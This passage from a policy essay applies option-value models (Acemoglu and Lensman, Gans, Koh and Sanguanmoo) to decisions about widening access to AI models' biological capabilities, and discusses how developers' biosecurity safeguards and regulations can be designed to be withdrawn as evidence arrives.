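| 1.1 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 8 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 26 years |

If every sector adopted the new technology at once and a disaster followed, half of them would be unable to switch back, including half of those with the worst damage. When the most vulnerable sectors adopt it last, they are still using the old technology if bad news comes early.

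The model's oddest result is in the right-hand column. Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive, yet the two more vulnerable sectors should wait longer for it. At 4% growth, the loss from being stuck is 25 + 90 = 115 in the worked case, and the limit on μλη falls from 0.14% to 0.09%. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology. The other is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

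In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where the new technology has no head start in output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. These figures depend on parameters that nobody has measured. The 20% chance of disaster, for instance, is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Faster growth delays adoption in this example, but sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output should adopt sooner if growth is faster, as the sector in the top row nearly illustrates.

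### When use brings the information

Waiting also delays what people can learn only from use. Gans made this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman, whose assumption he calls "lab learning". He thinks that before deployment, nobody can properly assess harms such as misinformation or disruption to schools.

Developers use the same argument. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named biology among the areas where he expected serious problems. He still believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

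Gans's model has two periods. In each, full use brings a benefit of b and, if the technology is harmful, also causes harm of d. The probability that it is harmful is μ. If a share x of people use a harmful technology in the first period, society discovers the harm with probability x. Suppose b is 1, d is 10, and benefits in the second period count 95% as much as benefits in the first. If society could not learn from early use, it should open access only if μ is below 10%.

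Now suppose that use reveals any harm and society can withdraw access afterwards. Opening fully is worth 1 − 10μ in the first period. In the second, society continues only if the technology is safe, which adds 0.95 × (1 − μ). The total is positive if μ is below 1.95/10.95, or 17.8%. (The cutoff printed in a 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoffs.) If μ is between 10% and 17.8%, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is safe.

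If society can't withdraw access from people who already have it, the best starting share is ½ + (1 − 10μ)/(17.1μ), up to a μ of about 11.8%. Above that, nobody should have access. This table compares the best share in the first period:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, access reversible | Learning by doing, access irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
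| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes the optimist at 8% slow down. The pessimist at 11% would have refused access altogether, but opens to 45% because a partial release may reveal enough to justify a full one. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

Guerreiro and colleagues ask how large such an experiment should be. In their model, a developer can test a product on a limited number of users before a wider release. Each extra user raises the chance of an informative result by less than the one before, while the harm grows in proportion to the number of users.

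Some invented figures show how the best size for a test depends on the cost per user. Suppose a test with 10,000 users is certain to be informative, and a smaller one is informative with a probability equal to the square root of its share of 10,000. Each user costs society a net $1,000, and an informative result is worth $10 million. The best test then has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of an informative result. If each user costs $2,000 instead, the best test has only 625 users, a quarter as many.

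Developers would choose larger tests than this because they bear only part of the harm and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, are more optimistic than the public. A tax on actual harm wouldn't fully correct this, since optimistic developers would expect to owe little. A tax on expected harm would have to account for each developer's beliefs, which developers would have a reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator cap the number of test users, then approve or withdraw the product when the results arrive.

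They treat an irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator should compare only today's expected benefits and expected harm. But they get this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the option to hold back now and release later. For model weights, that would bring back the now-or-never comparison that undervalues waiting. Although a developer can't publish weights to just 2,500 people as a trial, it can test the model in other ways before publishing.

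### A limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, information comes from both time and use, and the developer usually has more of it than the regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both features in its model. In the model, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The developer gains more from success than society does, or loses less from harm. The regulator doesn't know how much extra information the developer has, or how far the developer's interests differ from the public's.

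Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. That path becomes the limit. The developer pays nothing as long as it stays below the limit, and is not allowed to exceed it. The regulator moves the limit as evidence arrives.

They prove that no other rule has a better worst case. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't improve on the path she would have chosen herself. If the developer knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit allows. A developer biased towards speed would do that only after seeing something worrying, and the public, which has more to lose, gains even more from this caution than the developer does.

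In the release example, suppose the government bars publication for a year and then allows it unless the imperfect test raises an alarm. The test catches 70% of dangerous models, and the rule is worth 7.1 if the company knows nothing beyond the test result. Now suppose the company privately knows which dangerous models the test missed, and would itself bear 15 of the 100 in harm. Its share of the harm would exceed the 12 in benefits, so it wouldn't publish those models, and the rule would be worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.7. The government can count on 7.1 without finding out what the company knows.

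Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that both has the best worst case and is one a regulator would keep to. A rule that paid developers to move up to the limit might give the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to stop paying, because without the payments a developer with private bad news might stop early.

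The theorem assumes a regulator who wants only what is best for the public. It shows that such a regulator has no reason to break her promise to raise the limit, but an official who fears blame for an attack might keep the limit low even after reassuring evidence.

The current proposals closest to a speed limit concern AI development rather than access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is simpler than Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, but it doesn't adjust to what people learn while waiting.

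It is also hard to say how fast capability is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike temperature, where each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A limit on access is easier to write than a limit on capability because a company can count users and requests. But one new user may add far more danger than the one before.

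### How well these models fit biology

Gans and Guerreiro et al. both assume that twice as many users do twice as much harm. But one successful attacker may be enough to cause an epidemic. Suppose ten of a hosted model's potential users would misuse it, and the company hosting it admits people at random. If it admits 1% of potential users, the chance that at least one of the ten gets in is about 10%. If it admits 10%, the chance is 65%, and if it admits 50%, the chance is 99.9%.

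Opening halfway can therefore be worse than opening fully or waiting. In the hosted version of the release example, suppose withdrawal after a year would leave 60 of the harm from a dangerous model. Opening fully is worth 14.8 − 6 = 8.8, and waiting is worth 10.8. Admitting a random half of users brings 2 of the first year's 4 in benefits but leaves almost all of the harm, so it is worth 2 + 10.8 − 6 = 6.8. This example lacks the convex harm that made a gradual start attractive in other models.

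Being able to switch off the technology also protects people less than Acemoglu and Lensman assume. In their model, a sector that can go back to the old technology escapes all further damage. A company that can close its hosted model within minutes would have an η near zero, so under the condition almost any gain would justify opening access immediately. But closing the model doesn't stop a virus that is already spreading. For biology, an analyst should set η to include the chance that the worst harm is under way before anyone acts. That chance may be high even when the off switch works perfectly.

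Biological damage also need not grow with output. A model that becomes twice as useful for designing industrial enzymes doesn't make an influenza pandemic twice as deadly. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) covers the case where damage stays fixed, in which faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. With damage fixed at 2 in the worked case, the limit on μλη rises from 0.41% at 3% growth to 0.50% at 4%, whereas it falls from 0.14% to 0.09% when damage grows with output. A stuck sector loses less when damage is fixed, because its output eventually outgrows the damage.

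Acemoglu and Lensman think it is more natural to assume that the damage from AI grows with its capability. That may be right for a model that gets better at correcting failed virus experiments, since this helps both vaccine researchers and attackers. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on which biological ability is improving, which a developer would have to test for each new version.

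The case for learning by doing is weakest where harmless use provides little evidence about misuse. A million students asking about cell division won't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and a careful attacker will try to look like a student. If full use in Gans's example revealed only one harmful technology in ten, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 17.8% to 10.5%, barely above the 10% that applies when nobody learns anything.

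Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. For rare biological misuse, though, years without an incident are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Biology has an advantage over misinformation or schooling because much of the danger can show up in a laboratory. Trials like Active Site's measure uplift without giving the public access, so waiting to widen access doesn't prevent that kind of learning.

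Other questions, such as how often people attempt misuse, how they try to get around the safeguards, and how much biologists gain, can be answered only by giving real users access. Altman's argument is reasonable for those questions, provided that the first users can't do irreparable harm while the company learns the answers.

### What graded access would look like

Each model suggests a different way to open up a hosted model's biological abilities:

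| Model | What to open first | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Subjects where misuse would do least damage | Falling estimates of the danger |
| Gans | Everything, if the developer can detect harm and withdraw access in time | No sign of harm from use |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited number of test users | A regulator's approval of the results |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | As much as the current limit allows | New evidence from tests or use |

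Under Acemoglu and Lensman's approach, a company might answer questions about biology coursework and plant breeding immediately, about protein design later, and about viruses that spread between people last. For governments that can't set a separate tax for each sector, they also describe a simpler policy that lets sectors with low potential damage choose when to adopt the technology and bars the others from using it before a set date. In biology, this would let someone get help with yeast without waiting for restrictions on virology to end.

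A date is a poor trigger for widening access to biological capabilities, though, because we learn little about rare misuse just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule would tie wider access to evidence. For example, a regulator could let 500 laboratories use an AI model's virology abilities, then raise the limit to 5,000 if a trial found little uplift and the safeguards withstood expert attacks. If the trial was inconclusive, the limit would stay at 500. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reduce the scale again, but a regulator can lower the limit for a hosted model, so she can start with a somewhat higher one.

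Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a recent example of a limited test. Such a release can show what a model does for the organisations admitted, but these are the users least likely to attack anyone. If a biology programme admitted only trusted laboratories and found no misuse, that would be weak evidence that strangers could safely be given the same abilities, and the developer would still need testers to play the attacker.

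Choosing the early users carefully is still worthwhile, because it affects the possible harm as well as what the company learns. In the hosted example, admitting a random half of users was worth 6.8. Suppose the company admits only biologists whose identity and purpose it has checked, as some access programmes already do. These users bring the same first-year benefits of 2, but because of the checks, withdrawing access would leave a harm of 10 instead of 60. This option is worth 2 + 10.8 − 1 = 11.8, and it is better than waiting as long as the remaining harm is below 20.

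Their work also provides information the company wouldn't get by waiting. If the model saves a vaccine team only a few days, the company has less reason to widen access further. If it saves them a year, the company has more reason to pay for a larger safety trial.

None of these schemes can widen access to published weights in stages, because the first person to download them can pass them to everyone else. A developer that wants to move gradually towards open release has to vary what it publishes. It could start with a model trained without hazardous virology data and add abilities in later versions, testing each version before publishing it.

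## Designing precautions that can be withdrawn

Widening access in stages works only if somebody lifts each restriction once the evidence allows it. In the release example, a government order to hold back the weights was worthwhile only if the chance that it would never end was below 44%. Whoever writes a precaution can lower that chance by specifying in advance how it will end.

### What to settle before the precaution starts

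A precaution that people can withdraw needs five things:

1. A named uncertainty. "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague to test, but "Does this model help novices make a virus?" is not.
2. The findings that would tighten the measure and the findings that would lift it.
3. A review date, with a rule for what happens if nobody decides by then.
4. Money for the test that would produce the findings.
5. A person or body that decides.

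For example, a company might send all questions about growing viruses to a weaker model until the end of 2027. It would pay an outside laboratory to run a trial with 600 novices by September 2027. If the trial found no significant benefit from the full model, the restriction would end. If the full model at least doubled the novices' odds of success, the company would extend the restriction to related subjects. After any other result, the restriction would stay for another year. A named safety officer would have to publish her decision within 30 days of the result.

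A restriction can start without money for the test, but its value depends on whether the test is run. In the release example, a year's hold is worth 10.8 if the company learns whether its model is dangerous and 2 if it learns nothing. If t is the chance that somebody runs the test, the hold is worth 2 + 8.8t. Releasing now is worth 6, so the hold is better only when t is above about 45%. A hold with no budget for testing can therefore be worse than no hold.

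### Safeguards adopted before anyone had shown the danger

AI developers have adopted several precautions against biological misuse that they could later relax:

| Measure | Main cost | Finding that could end it | Relaxed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Extra computing, some blocked legitimate questions | The model is below the danger threshold | No |
| OpenAI's "High" classification, July 2025 | Refusals and reviews of flagged requests | The model can't meaningfully help a novice | No, OpenAI extended it to GPT-5 |
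| Sending biology questions to a weaker model, June 2026 | Worse answers for biologists | A filter can separate safe questions from risky ones | Yes, in August 2026 |
| Vetted access for researchers, 2026 | Applications, monitoring, exclusion of some scientists | Unvetted users would add little risk | Yes, more organisations can apply |
| Leaving virus data out of open models | Weaker open tools for studying viruses | The full version would not help attackers | No known case |

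In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had determined whether the model needed them. Company policy required these safeguards for any model that had crossed a capability threshold or that the company could not yet show was well below one. They included classifiers to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

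The company had begun preparing these measures before it needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that later models might. Preparing early kept open the option of launching a later model on time with safeguards. A developer that starts building safeguards only after a worrying test must either delay its launch or launch without them.

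Anthropic said it was uncertain whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, promised to keep testing, and said that it "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if the model proved to be below it. The announcement set no date for this decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood that month, required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. Anthropic had therefore committed to checking whether to strengthen the safeguards, while loosening them remained optional.

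A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic only treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but those applied provisionally should end if the evidence turns out to be reassuring. This difference matters little unless someone is required to review the evidence.

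OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent system card* classed ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as having High biological and chemical capability. The company defines this as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do so. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards anyway, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification for the same reason.

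The Active Site trial addressed almost exactly the question on which OpenAI's threshold depends, but was too small to answer it, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results came out. A developer therefore also has to decide whether a precaution ends with the model it was written for or carries over to the next. Carrying it over makes sense while models are improving, but the precaution can then end only if somebody tests the current model.

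The rules for ending a precaution can change too. Anthropic's scaling policy dates from September 2023, and by April 2026 the company was using its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company now commits to at least ASL-3 protections for any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. This commitment makes it harder for the company to drop the safeguards under commercial pressure, though it can still rewrite the policy.

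### Sending biology questions to a weaker model

The relaxation of Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 is the clearest case of a developer loosening a biological safeguard. Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The company had learned to distinguish safe questions from risky ones more accurately, but had not concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had thought.

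Better filters are unlikely to reduce restrictions on professional biologists in the same way, because many of their requests could help make either a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that a large share of such questions still go to the older Opus 5, even when users choose the newer Fable 5.2. The filters also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless.

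Users pay for the weaker model's answer, and in biology they also pay for requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything. Anthropic says charging for these blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Innocent users therefore also pay for the filter's mistakes, although the company reports that these are rarest in biology and two other categories. Users can report wrongly blocked requests, which gives Anthropic some of the evidence it needs to narrow the filter, but the company has set no date for ending the restriction.

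The release of a new model is a natural time for a developer to review its precautions. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, Anthropic ran automated tests, had experts try to misuse the model, and held an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the company's next risk tier, so Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards. The tests could have led to tighter safeguards, and Anthropic published its reason for not tightening them.

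### Vetting the researchers

Vetted access separates the decision about a model from the decision about each user. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme, arranged with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos models for research. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations could take part. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that access was limited to American enterprises that did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had controls against abuse, and restricted use to approved people in secure settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from September.

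People without access can lose a lot. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. But part of this loss may come from safeguards rather than from using a weaker model. On a similar test, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A vetted scientist might therefore lose little by using Opus with looser safeguards, and allowing this would be a smaller step than giving more people access to the strongest model.

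Those admitted face burdens as well. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. OpenAI has a separate scheme for its ordinary models, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says that applicants must supply extra information about their organisation and planned work.

Developers should widen trusted-access programmes when they have evidence about how vetted users behave and how much the model helps them. That evidence is often missing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that evaluations have paid less consistent attention to trusted access than to ordinary public use. Professional credentials are not enough to show that a user is harmless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological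 weapons* reports that the users Anthropic blocked included scientists. A developer should decide before admitting anyone what kind of incident would lead it to suspend one user and what kind would lead it to close the whole programme.

### Leaving hazardous data out

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in the precaution before publishing the model. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. This makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses, including some who design vaccines. The developers can easily relax the exclusion by adding the missing data to a later version, but nobody can then remove the data from copies that people have already downloaded.

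Suppose the company in the release example can spend 1 to train a second version without the hazardous data. This version brings three-quarters of the benefits, 3 in the first year and 9 later. The company publishes it now and replaces it with the full version after a year if the full version proves safe. This plan is worth 3 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 9 − 1 = 13.7, compared with 10.8 for publishing nothing during that year.

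The comparison assumes that attackers can't train the missing knowledge back in. If the full model is dangerous, and people who retrained the filtered one would cause at least 29 of the 100 in harm, the plan is no better than waiting. A developer should therefore pay experts to attempt this before publication. If they succeed easily, leaving the data out protects hardly anyone, and the developer should reconsider publishing any version.

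### Definitions, expiry dates and reporting duties

A legislature that wants its rules to change with the evidence has to say who may change them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) illustrates the problem with not doing so using SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it somewhat overstates the contrast. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency with power over the definition could have changed it much faster.

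Training cost is an especially poor guide to risk in biology, because a specialised model can be far cheaper to train than a general chatbot. But an agency that can update a definition can also extend it to companies the legislature never meant to cover. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed limit to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups. Winter and Bullock would confine the agency's power to a limited subject and have elected officials oversee it.

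An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. In the release example, suppose such a clause lowers the chance that a hold on a safe model becomes permanent from 30% to 10%. This is worth 0.2 × 10.8 = 2.2. But the clause might let a hold lapse on a dangerous model, which the company would then publish. Each percentage point of that risk reduces the benefit by 0.088, so the clause does more harm than good if the risk is above 25%.

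Legislatures are slow. According to Winter and Bullock, only 27 bills became US law in 2023. A temporary statute can lapse, or a permanent one stay in force, because Congress is too busy to act. Congress could instead let an agency decide whether to renew a precaution, within limits set by law.

The law should also specify what happens if the expiry date arrives without evidence. If none is coming, the company in the release example should publish the weights if the chance of danger is below 12% and keep them private if it is above. If a trial is late, a short extension is usually better. Suppose the later benefits of 12 would arrive evenly over three years, and a perfect test needs four more months. The delay reduces the benefits to 10.7, and the model has a 90% chance of being safe, so extending the hold is worth 0.9 × 10.7 = 9.6, while letting it lapse is worth 2. Letting a filter on a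 hosted model lapse matters less because the company can put it back.

Reporting duties restrict very little and inform the other decisions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general models to report serious incidents to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty's value depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". If the term covered only harm that had already happened, developers would not have to report foiled attempts, which are among the best evidence about rare misuse.

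A duty to give notice before publishing model weights could do far more good than harm. In the release example, a month's notice would delay benefits worth about 0.33. Suppose officials use the month to test the model, can stop its release, and raise no false alarms. The notice is then worthwhile if they catch as few as 4% of dangerous models. This result depends on officials having the power to stop a release.

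### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how it would do so, that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that an agency able to provide it takes years to build. In the meantime, they want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for testing, set security standards, and hire experts.

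This is better than simply waiting to pass a law, because a government that learns of a danger gains little from the information if it has no staff who understand it and no power to respond. Most of the measures also involve little work for developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

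They go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. That argument doesn't help an official choose between two programmes that both have a 5% chance.

The proposal also applies to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass a substantial federal law in its place.

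The proposal leaves open when governments should use the capacity it would build. A reader commenting on Bullock's shorter version of the essay points out that this decision is separate from building the capacity, and harder. Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. He and Winter want governments to act "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed", but for rare biological misuse this may not become clear until after an outbreak.

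Their essay does suggest part of an answer, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a legislature could decide now that if a trial finds a model at least doubles novices' success, its developer may not publish the weights until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. The legislators would still have to agree on the condition, but they could do so before they knew which company it would affect.

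A written condition also matters because the people who apply it will change. Another reader noted that, after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposal because a government might abuse them. Those powers would be the quickest way to stop a dangerous release, so without them it is more important to agree on ordinary powers in advance.

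### What official guidance says about options

US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. A draft revision from April 2023 said that treating a rule as an option may be useful in some situations, such as when the rule concerns an endangered species. It also warned that delay can be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* called this approach too narrow, because rules themselves are hard to reverse. It recommended that agencies assess how easily they could revoke each rule, how uncertain its effects are, and what they would gain by postponing it.

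The White House issued the final revision of the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The 2003 version also covers options. Under it, agencies can count the value of waiting for information as a cost of acting now, and should carefully analyse the harm that delay might do to public health. Agencies therefore have official support for weighing both kinds of irreversibility, but the circular does not bind Congress or a company deciding whether to publish a model.

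The Center for Growth and Opportunity also cites the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, who argues that an agency choosing between two reversible policies with the same expected benefit should pick the one with the more uncertain outcome, because it can keep the policy if the result is good and repeal it if the result is bad. In biology this holds only if repeal also ends the harm. Restoring a filter would not end an epidemic that had already begun.

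*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published by George Washington University in September 2026, argues that regulators should by default revise their rules for new technologies as they learn, through periodic reviews. For extreme outcomes, it recommends that officials first specify the outcomes, then use imagined scenarios to prepare for them. Published model weights need this separate treatment because a periodic review would come too late to withdraw them.

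The paper also predicts that people will react to rules, for instance by getting around them, and concludes that governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it. The easier it is for users refused by one company to switch to an open-weight model, the more governments should rely on vaccines and surveillance, which work regardless of which model an attacker used.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They still think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be so severe. Following this advice has fewer drawbacks when officials can abandon a precaution in practice.

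### How these designs fail

Sometimes nobody measures the thing that is supposed to trigger a change in a precaution, so the precaution stays as strict or as loose as it was, whatever the danger. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims, says that the company's safeguards against AI systems pursuing unintended goals appear to depend mainly on a model's "autonomy", which OpenAI doesn't seem to measure. More tests exist for biological risk, but GovAI finds them hard to compare across developers because methods, baselines and report formats differ. It recommends a standard way to report uplift and a named response for each threshold.

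Reviews can also take place on schedule but always end in renewal. Congress wrote parts of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then extended them several times. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67% of US regulations have never been updated. Some of those rules may not need updating, so the figure doesn't show how many should have changed. But The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that institutions tend to prefer stability, partly because agreement on a rule is hard to reach.

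Outsiders can use a measure's renewal record to check whether its reviews are genuine. Suppose officials say that each yearly review has a 30% chance of ending the measure. The chance of five renewals in a row is 17%, and the chance of ten is under 3%. A long run of renewals therefore suggests that the true chance was lower than officials said, unless each review found new evidence of danger. To help keep reviews genuine, a law could require officials to state before each one which result would end the measure. If there is no result yet, the law could allow an extension only for as long as a named test needs.

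Waiting to regulate can become a habit in the same way. Legislators learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a year without one, but each such year would seem to confirm Rinehart's advice to wait and see where problems arise. Legislators can avoid this by holding inaction to the same standard as a rule. A legislature that decides against restricting open-weight models this year could name the trial it is waiting for, fund it, and set a date to vote on the result.
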